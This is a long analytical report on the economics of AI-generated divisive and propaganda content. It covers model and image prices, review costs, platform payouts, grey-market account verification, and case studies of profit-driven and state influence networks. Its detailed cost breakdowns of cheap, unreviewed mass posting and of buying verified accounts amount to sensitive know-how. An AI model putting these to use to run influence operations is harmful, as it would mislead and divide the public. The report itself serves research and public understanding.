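The best models cost nearly as much per token as GPT-4 did, and more per post if they reason first. The drop in price has come from cheaper models such as GPT-6 Luna, which costs less than a hundredth as much as GPT-4 did. Prices can also rise. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million output tokens for V4-Flash, then raised the price to more than twice that, even at off-peak times.

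Operators don't have to pay list prices. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined texts from a real influence campaign and concluded that Llama 3 models had most likely written them. Anyone can download those models, so an operator who runs them pays for hardware and electricity.

Longer texts have become cheap too. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded the cost of generating false news articles with seven models. An article cost 1.45 cents on average, with a range of 0.13 to 4.34 cents across models. Fact-checking an article with an AI agent cost between 15 and 22 cents. The average cost of generating a whole article was therefore close to the one cent that Musser allowed for a tweet.

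Cheaper inference changes the cost of a reviewed post only slightly. At GPT-6 Luna's price, in the last column, the cost falls from $0.13 to $0.12 and the saving rises from 70% to 73%, because most of the money goes to the reviewer. The effect is larger where labour is cheapest. For a comment that costs 10 cents to write by hand, the saving rises from 60% to 73%.

### What better models do to review

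Even if every draft were usable, a reviewed post would cost about nine cents because someone would have to read it. The large remaining saving comes from posting drafts without review.

Suppose a bad post costs an operator H dollars in lost followers or a banned account. Reading a draft costs $0.088 and catches a bad one with probability 1 − p, where p is the share of drafts that are usable, so review is worth paying for only if H × (1 − p) is more than $0.088. A bad post would have to do more than 35 cents of damage to justify review when 75% of drafts are usable, and more than $8.80 when 99% are. Better models therefore save money mainly by making review unnecessary for people whose accounts are cheap to replace. An operation that has spent years building a believable persona will probably keep paying for review.

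At least one person has been paid for posts that he could not properly check, since a business like his can use any draft that people will watch. A man in Pakistan who publishes anti-Muslim AI videos for British audiences told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that he earned around $1,500 a month from a single Facebook page. He said that he did not speak proper English or understand the text, according to The Siasat Daily's *Pakistani Muslim earns millions of views spreading anti-Islam hate in UK*.

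Software can also review the content. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) used small language models to produce political content in the voice of preset personas, and another small model to evaluate it without human involvement. This suggests that production could be automated, but one model's rating of another's output is weak evidence that readers would find it convincing.

Refusals reduce the savings from using a model. When Huang and colleagues directly asked the seven models to invent a false article, the models refused about 68% of the time, and they refused 85% of direct requests to distort a true one. Musser's formula probably overstates the cost of refusals, since it counts full review time for every rejected draft and a refusal takes a second to recognize. A model also has much less reason to refuse a post like the one about the Millbrook library, which reports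 a real vote and draws an unkind conclusion. Skipping review risks publishing the refusals themselves, and Musser mentions Twitter accounts that had posted ChatGPT's refusal messages as tweets.

### Pictures, video and translation

Most pages that profit from outrage need pictures, and generating a picture now costs far more than generating its caption. Google charges about 3.4 cents for an image from its cheapest current image model, or half that if the customer can wait. If the owner of Millbrook Voices discards one picture in four, each one he publishes costs about 4.5 cents, so the five cents per post assumed earlier was realistic.

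No equivalent of Musser's wage data exists for illustrators or film crews, but the same wages give a sense of scale. At $5.47 an hour, the midpoint of Musser's range, the 3.4-cent price of a generated picture pays for 22 seconds of work, which is too little time to draw a girl outside a padlocked library. Google charges about 10 cents per second for generated video, so a 30-second clip costs $3, enough to pay the same worker for 33 minutes. Staging, filming and editing an invented scene would take far longer. A slideshow of five generated pictures with half a minute of synthetic speech costs about 18 cents.

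Translation may have changed even more, because operators would otherwise have to hire someone who knows the language. Google's live speech translation covers more than 70 languages at about 3.7 cents a minute, and translating a caption costs a small fraction of a cent. Musser notes that clumsy phrasing and mistranslated idioms have often exposed foreign campaigns, so fluent text also helps them avoid exposure, a benefit that a comparison of costs leaves out.

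These prices have probably fallen further than the price of a short post in the operator's own language. But the operator saves money only if it needs new content, since copying existing content was already nearly free.

### How many views pay for a post

For someone who posts for money, the cost matters in relation to the payout:

break-even views = 1,000 × cost per post / payout per thousand views

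Few payout figures are public. Fortune (2024) reported that a man who posted on X for clients earned them 3 to 10 cents per thousand views, mostly on written posts. Another creator said that 30 million impressions had earned $102.57, about a third of a cent per thousand. The table uses all three rates.

| Type of post | Cost | Views needed at 10 cents per thousand | At 3 cents | At 0.34 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
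| Written by a person | $0.44 | 4,400 | 14,700 | 129,000 |
| Written by a model and reviewed | $0.13 | 1,300 | 4,300 | 38,000 |
| Written by a model, not reviewed | $0.01 | 100 | 330 | 2,900 |

The unreviewed post would need about six views at the highest of these rates if written with GPT-6 Luna. Adding a 3.4-cent picture raises the number to roughly 350.

These rates come from a scheme that X ended on September 7, 2026, and has replaced with one for original content, according to X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*. Video can also pay much more. The YouTuber MrBeast received $1.68 per thousand views for a long video on X, although the man who posted for clients suspected that Elon Musk had arranged a generous payout. At 10 cents per thousand paid views, the operator in Pakistan would have needed 15 million a month to earn his $1,500, so Facebook probably paid him a higher rate.

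However, Facebook pays only for qualified views, which exclude, among others, views of material crossposted from someone else's page. If only half of a post's views qualify, it needs twice as many views to earn the same amount.

The lowest cost favours an operator who posts in bulk and keeps whatever succeeds. Suppose that 10 posts in every 10,000 reach half a million people each and the rest reach 50. Together they would get about 5.5 million views, worth $550 at 10 cents per thousand. Having people write the posts would cost $4,400, and having people review machine drafts would cost $1,300, so both methods would lose money. Unreviewed machine posts would cost $100, leaving a profit of $450, and the operator wouldn't need to predict which ten would succeed.

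The cheap posts have shown him what draws views, so he can make more like those ten. If the follow-ups average 5,000 views, each earns 50 cents, which would be enough to pay even a human writer. An operator who works this way can end up attacking Democrats or Muslims without having any opinion about them, because he copies whatever succeeded before, and that often includes attacks.

The example assumes that the ten-thousandth post has as good a chance as the first. It probably doesn't unless he spreads the posts over many accounts, and accounts cost money.

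### Accounts, audiences and takedowns

Most platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and grey-market vendors sell access to numbers that can receive the codes. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks prices in this market for more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, verifying an account in the year to July 2025 cost an average of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

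Prices vary far more by country. The average was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, compared with $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. High prices in one country give its voters limited protection, because an account registered in Russia can post on Facebook about an American election. WhatsApp and Telegram show the country of a user's phone number, so operators on those apps have more reason to buy accounts with local numbers. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

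An account that costs 10 cents and survives for 100 posts adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each post. If the platform removes the account after one post, it adds the full 10 cents, ten times the cost of an unreviewed machine post. Some purchases also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. A buyer who had to pay for failed attempts would pay the first provider almost five times its listed price for each verified account.

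Verifying a new account costs less than building an audience for it, because it starts with no followers. Suppose a worker on $5.47 an hour spends 40 hours building an audience for a page, and the platform removes the page after 500 posts. The lost work costs about $219, or $0.44 per post, which is also what it costs to have a person write one. Using machine-written text that a person reviews would then reduce the total cost per post from $0.88 to $0.57. This saves 35% overall, compared with 70% on writing alone. The overall saving would be smaller if the platform removed pages sooner.

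Operators can buy fake engagement instead. A 2022 study cited by the University of Cambridge found that just over ten dollars bought about 90,000 views or 200 comments. That is about five cents a comment, including posting, or about half the cost of the writing alone at Cyber Front Z's wages. Crude comments were already very cheap in 2022, so language models can't have saved buyers much.

Musser acknowledges that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the content. The total saving therefore depends on writing's share of the budget. If an influence operation spends 20% of its money on writing, a 70% saving on writing reduces the total by 14%, and even free text would reduce it by only 20%. With the 14% reduction, the operation could expand all its activities by about 16% on its original budget. For someone with one established page and no staff, writing might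 account for 80% of the cost, and the same saving on writing would reduce the total by 56%. Cheap text therefore most helps small operators who already have an audience, and people who could not have afforded to start when every post needed a writer.

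## Who makes divisive content with AI for money?

Most of the people known to make divisive AI content for money live far from the countries they post about and earn their money from advertising. Few show much interest in which side wins the arguments they start. Reporters and researchers have traced several such businesses since late 2025, and each used generative models for a different task. The known cases probably overrepresent careless operators, because investigators linked pages partly through repeated captions and grammatical mistakes.

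### How the business works

An operator starts by choosing an audience. Advertisers generally pay more to reach people in rich countries, so a thousand views from Britain usually earn more than a thousand from Sri Lanka. The money also buys more if the operator lives where the cost of living is low.

Next he looks for a subject that spreads. Geeth Sooriyapura, an influencer linked to a network of British-looking Facebook pages run from Sri Lanka, said he targets "old people … because they are the ones who don't like immigrants", according to DeSmog's *Sri Lankan 'Grifters' Pumping Out AI 'Energy Policy Rage Bait'* (2026). The subject can change whenever another does better. One page in the network had represented a Mexican church before it switched abruptly to anti-migrant posts. DeSmog also found Sri Lankan pages provoking British readers over energy policy.

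The creator then makes posts in bulk. One Pakistani creator learned the trade partly from a video tutorial that shows how little work this takes. The presenter asks a chatbot for trending news, pastes the answer into an app that turns it into a video, and has another chatbot make the thumbnail.

Operators can earn money through a platform's payout programme, but many earn it elsewhere. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes at least 500 Facebook pages, with 2.8 million followers in total, that pose as small American newsrooms. The pages mix posts that portray Muslims and immigrants as threats with death hoaxes and celebrity gossip. They lead readers to 39 websites that carry Google advertisements, so the operators can profit from Facebook's users without belonging to Facebook's payout programme. Of the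 119 pages whose administrators' locations Facebook discloses, 56 have at least one administrator in Cambodia.

Others use hostile posts to find people to defraud. In a joint investigation with CNN, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate found overseas scammers on X who used anti-Muslim posts to build audiences, then steered them towards fake cryptocurrency schemes.

Operators can also sell lessons. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, found creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines using YouTube influencers' lessons and guides sold on Telegram to learn how to make bizarre AI spam. The same skills work for hostile posts. People who sell lessons have a reason to exaggerate their earnings to attract students.

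### What Meta, YouTube and X pay for

Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before, according to Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026). Of that, 60% went to Reels, Facebook's name for both short and long videos, and about $1.2 billion went to photographs, text posts and Stories. EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules* cites Australian Broadcasting Corporation figures showing that about 16.2 million accounts shared the total. The average account therefore received about $185 for the year, though a few must have earned far more and most far less.

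Creators can express interest in Facebook's programme, but they need an invitation to join. Meta publishes no criteria for invitations and does not disclose how it weighs views, watch time and engagement when calculating payments (Cinque, 2026, *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*). The invitation requirement does not reliably exclude accounts that are repeatedly fact-checked. The Social Science Research Council's *(De)monetizing Repeat Disinformers* examined 290 Facebook pages that Meta's partners had each fact-checked at least ten times, and found that Meta had invited accounts with as many as 464 fact-checks.

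Under Meta's payment rules, content that discusses immigration in a polarising or inflammatory way is "restricted" and may earn less, or nothing. *Hate for profit* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that tracks extremism, found that Meta enforced this rule poorly. The rule affects only earnings, so a post can break it and stay on Facebook. It also concerns immigration, so it would not cover the library post from Millbrook.

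YouTube gives creators a share of its advertising revenue instead of paying for engagement. They get 55% of the revenue from ordinary videos and 45% from Shorts, its short vertical videos. YouTube (2026) announced in August that new channels will need 1,000 subscribers and either 8,000 hours of viewing in a year or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days before they get a share. From February 1, 2027, even channels already in the revenue-sharing program will need 10 million Shorts views in 90 days to earn advertising or subscription revenue from Shorts. The higher thresholds will make it harder to earn money from many small channels but will barely affect an operator with a few large ones.

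YouTube also refuses to pay for "inauthentic content", meaning mass-produced or repetitive videos. The rule covers AI videos that follow a generic template and add nothing of the creator's own. In July 2026 the company divided the category into generic or repetitive videos, off-putting videos, and AI personas who discuss sensitive topics. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) treats this as a tightening, but Tubefilter (2026) says that only the wording changed. TechRepublic lists health, finance and law as the sensitive topics, but not politics. YouTube's separate rules for advertisers can still limit what hateful or demeaning videos earn.

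X pays creators only for views by paying subscribers who see at least half of the post in the home feed. This rule is part of the *Original Content Rewards Program*, which replaced X's earlier scheme in September 2026. Fewer than 1% of users subscribe, according to Social Media Today, so most views earn nothing. To apply, creators need 500 verified followers and 500,000 views from verified users in 90 days. Creators in Sri Lanka, Vietnam and Cambodia can apply, but those in Pakistan can't.

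X does not pay for copied or misleading posts, or for posts made or published "using automated means". Social Media Today notes that X has not said whether AI-generated pictures count as automated. In March 2026 X proposed to stop rewarding creators for posts about the politics of countries other than their own, which would have hurt this business more than any of the rules above. Elon Musk dropped the plan after some of his favourite users complained.

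### Counts and claims

The table separates what outsiders counted in four operations from what the operators have said about themselves. The counts come from ISD, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) and *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026).

| Operation | What outsiders counted | What the operator claimed |
|---|---|---|
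| Sri Lankan Facebook network | 128 pages and groups; 1.6 million followers and members; 45 million views for the top ten posts | Earnings of $300,000; AI videos go viral up to ten times faster |
| Pakistani creator | 192,000 followers on one Facebook page; about 400,000 views for one video | $1,500 a month from that page |
| "Ghost creators" on YouTube | About a dozen channels; 45 million views; 90,000 comments | More than 500 presenters; "billions" of views a month |
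| Facebook network run largely from Vietnam | 340 pages; 355,296 posts; 95 million reactions, comments and shares | – |

None of the outside figures measures income. Only the platforms and advertising companies know what they paid, and they have not published it for any of these operations.

### Pictures for British readers

The Sri Lankan network consisted of 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups, mostly created or repurposed between April and September 2025. They had patriotic British names, and some listed invented British addresses. More than 90% featured recent arguments about migration, and nearly all of that material was hostile. Posts called migrants "invaders" and Islam "a cancer". The pages and groups had 1.6 million followers and members in total, but probably reached fewer individual people than that, since one person can follow several pages.

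The network's most popular post, with 8.3 million views, showed images from a real event rather than AI-generated ones. They came from "Unite the Kingdom", an anti-migrant rally in London in September 2025, and the caption was "Britain is awake". AI pictures were also popular. The most popular one showed soldiers on the cliffs of Dover, with a question about whether the military should secure the borders. It got 123,000 likes, which must put it among the network's six most liked posts, since the seventh got 85,000.

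AI contributed much less to the writing. The pages repeatedly misused the verb "to be" and asked readers to "fallow" them, mistakes a language model would hardly ever make, so someone was evidently still writing many of the captions by hand. Two politicians from the right-wing party Reform UK shared the network's posts despite the mistakes.

ISD concluded, on good evidence, that the motive was money. Some pages occasionally posted in favour of immigration, which a committed opponent of immigration would not do. The man who appears to run the network also sold an online course in which he recommended political subjects because they go viral quickly, and showed how to use ChatGPT to find trending news. On the day of the rally, he asked the people managing his "UK pages" how many users they had reached.

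Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports his claim to have earned $300,000, which is harder to judge. If all of it had come from the 45 million views of the top ten posts, Facebook would have had to pay $6.67 per thousand views, dozens of times the 3 to 10 cents that one man reported earning on X. But the network published many other posts, and he may be counting several years of work. Even if the figure is right, it is not all profit, because 56 of the pages bought advertisements on Meta's platforms. His claim that AI videos go viral up to ten times faster was also part of a sales pitch to people who were paying to learn how to make them.

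### Words in a language the owner barely read

The Pakistani creator depended on AI for language more than anyone else in these cases. He posted calls to deport all Muslims from Britain on his Facebook page, Britain Today, though he is a devout Muslim who also runs accounts that share Quran verses. "I just knew that I was getting views," he told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which interviewed him in Urdu.

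He said AI produced everything on the page, including its name. Soon after war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026, he posted a video in which an AI likeness of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, wore Islamic dress and praised "violent Muslim immigrants". The video drew around 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram, although Franz Wild, the editor of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, thought it looked more like a glitchy video game than real footage.

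He overstated how much AI did, since he also copied real protest videos from X and TikTok. Other posts paired real footage of Sadiq Khan, London's Muslim mayor, with hostile captions. One showed him at a public meal during Ramadan, which the caption described as a "colonisation event". AI was useful for writing English captions that suited the audience, while the footage was free.

His ignorance may be partly an excuse. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism thinks it unlikely that he missed the visual clues. He deleted many posts after the interview and promised to avoid the subject, but many others stayed on his Instagram account until Meta removed the account. The $1,500 a month is also his own figure, but he had less reason to inflate it than Sooriyapura did, since he says he teaches his students for free. It is about eight times what the average paid Facebook account receives in a year.

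Without AI, he could have hired a writer, copied other people's captions or stuck to the Quran. Copying would have been the cheapest way to keep making hostile posts, so it is hard to say how many of his posts exist only because of AI.

### Scripts for human presenters

Caleb Chan, a recent graduate of the University of Chicago, runs Virelox, a company that pays "ghost creators" to read news commentary on camera for YouTube. The scripts were probably written by AI. Tani and Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, linked Virelox to about a dozen channels that mostly attacked Democratic politicians. The presenters posed as independent commentators. One of them, "William", was an actor who had appeared in commercials. He told Tani that he was a paid spokesperson and that his broker was "Casgains", the name of another of Chan's businesses.

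The evidence that AI wrote the scripts is circumstantial. Seven channels used the sentence "here's the part that should stop you cold", and five used the phrase "not a rounding error". A human writer with a template could produce the same repetition. But Chan had written on X that he used "AI + systems, heavy emphasis on the AI part" to launch an average of two channels a day.

Chan says Virelox does not work for political campaigns, ideological organisations or paying clients, and accepts no political sponsorship. He also denies using deepfake avatars, AI-generated news anchors or automated spam bots, and says he employs more than 50 scriptwriters, editors, researchers and hosts. His denial does not rule out that the scriptwriters use AI, and he did not answer Tani's further questions.

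The political positions of these channels can mean little. The presenter "Felmon" attacked Trump on a channel called Felmon's Talk Show until it stopped posting in May 2026, as fewer of its videos were becoming popular. A few weeks later he appeared on New York Reports, a pro-Trump channel, and began making daily videos criticising Democrats. Virelox denies any connection with New York Reports, but William's page of web links led to Felmon's Talk Show. Tani also found an internal dashboard that labelled several of the network's channels "anti-Dem", which seems to be a product category more than a political belief.

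A casting notice offered $26 a video. The most successful of William's videos that Tani mentions had more than 474,000 views, so at that price its presenter would have cost about 5 cents per thousand views. An actor may be cheaper than generated footage. Google charges ten cents a second for AI video, so a five-minute monologue would cost $30, although software that only animates a talking head may cost less. With actors presenting the videos, AI would still have saved money on the writing and made it possible to run many channels at once.

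Chan's claim of billions of views a month covers app advertising as well as politics, so Riddance's count of 45 million views does not disprove it. But that count covers several months and is about 2% of two billion. Tani says a small media company with this many views can make tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. This is an estimate of what is possible and is weak evidence of Chan's actual income.

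The dashboard also showed that about 85% of the audience for one of Chan's channels was American and 80% was over 55. Three of Chan's other channels had nearly the same profile. Sooriyapura said he was looking for the same kind of audience in Britain.

### Bulk stories from Vietnam

The network that Lavigne and colleagues traced from Canada depends mainly on the volume of its posts. Its 340 pages post invented stories about politics, celebrities and sport to readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, and link to fake news websites that carry advertisements. On its busiest day, May 4, 2026, the network published 3,919 posts, or nearly 12 per page. Canadian companies and public bodies have unknowingly helped fund it, because automated systems decide where their advertisements appear.

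Individual posts did not do especially well. Since the start of 2025 they have averaged about 267 reactions, comments and shares each, and the typical post probably got fewer, because a few hits usually raise an average like this. Matching the likes on the Sri Lankan picture of soldiers at Dover would take about 460 average posts. The network still collected 95 million interactions because it published so much.

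Writing all 355,296 posts by hand would have cost about $156,000 at the average of $0.44 that Musser calculated for a human-written post, compared with about $3,600 at one cent per unreviewed machine post. The real saving was probably smaller, because the pages recycled the same stories and often changed only the name of the public figure. But the posts also led to whole articles, which take a person much longer to write than a caption.

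Lavigne and colleagues also checked stories from the pages that covered Canadian news, which had published 5,894 posts. Of the stories checked, 54% were false or unsupported, typically because they attached an invented quotation, statistic or dramatic scene to a real topic. This percentage applies only to those pages, and it doesn't measure how much of the network's output attacked anyone. The network used the same story templates for politicians from opposing parties, which suggests that it had no political allegiance.

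### People who mean it

Some people post this material for political reasons. In May 2026, BBC Panorama and the podcast Top Comment identified dozens of interconnected Facebook and Instagram accounts that shared anti-immigration AI videos about Britain. For *Anti-immigration AI videos traced to overseas fakers, BBC finds*, Spring asked several of the owners why they posted the videos. One said he wanted engagement because it "boosts my followers and money", and Instagram was paying him. But two people behind an account with more than 20 million views, which depicted British cities in 2050 as filthy and full of Muslims, said they earned nothing from it and wanted to warn voters. A man in the West Midlands said he coordinated his posts with accounts in India, Pakistan and Singapore for a shared political goal.

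Their answers are no easier to verify than claims about income. People may claim to act on principle when they post for money, or claim to want only money when they have a political sponsor. The accounts' posts are better evidence of motive. Several accounts had switched to British immigration from subjects such as "Life in the USA", and some had tried posts more sympathetic to migrants, as the Sri Lankan pages did.

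The BBC's findings also help explain why obvious fakes can succeed. One viewer commented, "It's probably AI but the fact is that he is right about everything", under a video on a page that claimed to be from Yorkshire but was run from Sri Lanka. Better image models would make little difference to such a viewer, because the video already expressed what the viewer thought.

Platforms pay committed extremists too. In August 2026, ABC News Verify, an investigative team at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, found that Facebook was paying Australian accounts whose owners included "a white nationalist with Neo-Nazi links and a prominent anti-vaxxer" (quoted in RMIT's *The Repost*, 2026). *Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook* (Landymore, 2026) uses stronger language, calling the recipients prominent neo-Nazi accounts. Meta did not answer questions about individual pages, so nobody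 outside the company knows whether these people earned a living or a few dollars. People with sincere views and a following don't need AI to make divisive posts, but Facebook's programme gives them the same financial incentive to make more as it gives strangers abroad.

An earlier investigation by ABC News Verify, in March 2026, found accounts that were more like the Vietnamese business. The team examined about 370 images that 14 foreign-run accounts had posted about Australian politics in one week. More than half featured Pauline Hanson, the leader of the anti-immigration party One Nation, usually as a heroine battling her opponents. Most of the accounts seemed to be run for money, more often by linking to fake news websites than through Meta's payout programme, according to RMIT's *The Repost #10* (2026).

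### What has changed since 2016

People were making money from political clickbait before generative models existed. Before the 2016 American election, BuzzFeed News traced more than 100 pro-Trump websites to Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia. The young people who ran them took many of their stories from American sites, spread them through Facebook and earned money from advertisements. Some had first tried supporting Bernie Sanders, but pro-Trump stories drew more readers.

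The networks in Vietnam and Cambodia work in almost the same way. People who made money from hoaxes before AI are also still doing it. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reports that Meta's payout programme now rewards viral hoaxes, citing Christopher Blair, an American whose hoax pages its reporter first covered in 2017. Indicator also found 95 Facebook pages that regularly posted made-up headlines, which have always been cheap to produce. These pages had more than 7.7 million followers, more than the Sri Lankan and Cambodian networks combined.

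Operators in Veles got around their poor English by copying stories that Americans had already written. Copying works less well now that X refuses to pay for copied posts and Facebook says it favours original ones. Generative models let operators with poor English produce new material on any subject, with a different version for each page they run. AI therefore probably helps them most where platforms have made copying unprofitable, and least where a stolen video or a one-line hoax would earn just as much.

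Platforms have also changed how they pay. The people in Veles earned their income from advertisements on their websites. Facebook's present programme, which Meta introduced in October 2024, pays directly for photographs and text, so someone with a phone and an invitation doesn't need a website. Most of the Sri Lankan pages appeared or changed subject within a year of the programme's launch. In January 2025, Meta also announced that it would stop working with American fact-checkers and cut back the automated systems that limited the spread of false posts, as Nieman Lab reported. Direct payment, looser checks and cheap AI arrived at about the same time, so the growth in this business since 2024 is not enough evidence to tell how much of it AI caused.

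## What have state-backed and political influence operations gained from generative models?

Generative models have helped influence operations produce more content in better language, but there is little sign so far that the operations have gained audiences. In the cases that AI companies described in 2026, machine-written comments usually drew almost no reaction. The operations that spread most widely relied on news outlets, unwitting schools or accounts that already had followers. All of this evidence comes from detected operations, which may not be the most successful.

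### A Russian site before and after

The best before-and-after evidence concerns DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023, an average of 94 a day. The site's journalists were fictional. Most of the articles were filler that made the site look genuine when it published an invented story, usually about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated its false claim that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

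Until September 20, 2023, DC Weekly copied its filler word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day, searches for phrases from its articles found no match, but the articles had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published the same day on other sites. One of the first of these articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

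Other articles included stray text from the model that revealed its instructions. One such passage described the article as favouring Trump and the Republicans and showing Democrats and Biden in a negative light. The operators were using the model to rewrite other people's news to express out-group animosity.

After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in an earlier baseline period. Wack and colleagues chose that busier period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch. Cheaper writing probably doesn't explain the increase, because the site had been copying its articles, which cost almost nothing. The model probably helped by giving the operators more material. The sites they had copied from had the slant the operators wanted but published a limited number of articles. With a model, the operators could take stories from Fox News or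 Russian state media, translate them where necessary and add the slant. They also had the model score stories for importance, which may have saved time in choosing them.

The subjects changed too. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic scores zero, and one spread evenly over all 28 topics scores highest. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though the paper calls it almost double. Because each article is scored separately, the higher average shows that a typical article mixed more topics, but the site as a whole may not have covered more subjects than before.

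A separate classifier scored articles from 0 to 1 on whether they mentioned particular subjects. Between June and October 2023, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after Wack and colleagues controlled for coverage of Israel and Ukraine. But DC Weekly changed its sources when it adopted the model, so the increases may reflect what Fox News covered.

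To test whether the articles had become less convincing, the researchers randomly chose ten about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Participants said how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. The test largely repeats one from Goldstein and colleagues' *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the site's credibility barely changed. The comparison was fairly demanding for the model because professional writers had presumably produced most of the copied articles.

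The survey can't show how the articles affected DC Weekly's real readers. Its participants had agreed to read an article that most people would have scrolled past, and they answered questions straight afterwards. The study also didn't measure how many people visited the site before or after the switch, so output could have risen 2.4 times without any increase in readers. The survey questions were about claims concerning Ukraine, so it is unknown whether the articles that attacked Democrats made anyone dislike Democrats more.

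### Stories that spread beyond the site

An influence operation may not need its filler to persuade anyone if people talk about its invented stories. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, two of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, have since traced false stories about Zelensky from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 as they moved from social media posts to people's Google searches. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes the aim of such operations as changing what people talk about, more than what they believe.

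A recent American case followed this pattern. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its claims to users. An actor could have made the same accusation on camera, so it is hard to attribute the video's spread to the use of AI to make it.

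### Trump supporters who don't exist

In early 2026, hundreds of TikTok accounts showed AI-generated videos of good-looking young people praising Donald Trump and complaining about the "radical left". A New York Times investigation, also published in The Star as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), found at least 304 accounts that shared the videos. Several had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views. Trump reposted one avatar, which had made unfounded claims about California's governor. Many commenters seemed to think the people were real, although bots may have inflated the engagement.

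The estimate of $1 to $3 per post comes from Zuhair Lakhani, whose company, Doublespeed, sells synthetic influencers to advertisers. He has a reason to make the posts sound cheap, but his estimate is plausible. Google charges ten cents a second for generated video, so $1 to $3 buys 10 to 30 seconds. One account that the Times followed from early February had posted 37 videos by the time the investigation appeared in April. If all 304 accounts had posted that many, the videos would have cost about $11,000 to $34,000, which a small business could afford.

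Nobody has established who ran the accounts. TikTok reviewed them, found "zero indication of covert influence operations" and concluded that they belonged to spammers looking for engagement. The accounts resemble the profit-driven networks in Sri Lanka and Vietnam. They reused captions, called Trump their favourite "presidont", and gave one avatar a heavy foreign accent that became American a day later. But a contractor working for a foreign government could make the same mistakes, and TikTok did not explain in its statement how it had ruled that out. The Republican National Committee said it was not involved. Lakhani said that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all asked Doublespeed for political work, and that it had refused but other companies accept such work.

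Many of the videos were also friendly in tone. A blonde, a brunette and a redhead each told viewers that anyone who supported Trump had "just made a friend". Appeals to in-group solidarity like this also drew extra engagement in the study by Marks and colleagues. The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of how much hostility they added.

The political purpose was clearer in Moldova. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes a network that had already campaigned against the European Union and the governing party. One of its leading accounts posted AI-generated scenes of a prosperous Soviet Union beside scenes of poverty in Moldova today.

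### How OpenAI grades an operation

OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published in 2020. Grades run from 1 to 6, based on how far an operation's content spreads. The table shows the grades OpenAI gave the operations it described in 2026.

| Category | How far the content spread | OpenAI's cases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
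| 1 | One community on one platform | Two Chinese campaigns about American technology |
| 2 | Several platforms but one community on each, or several communities on one platform | – |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | A supposed research institute promoted from Russia (low end); posts linked to Russia's Rybar network (high end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | A campaign defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina; pro-Russian articles in Africa (both low end) |
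| 5 | Celebrities or other public figures | A Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | – |

The grade doesn't depend on how many people saw the content or believed it. The campaign in Argentina reached Category 4 because regional news sites ran some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. The posts linked to Rybar stayed in Category 3, even though one had more than 150,000 views.

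That post is part of the clearest comparison between output and audience, in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user linked to Rybar asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six different X accounts posted one each. The most popular tweet got its 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than AI having written the tweets. Six tweets with different wording can't settle the question, but all six took the operators about the same effort to write, and ChatGPT could not supply the followers.

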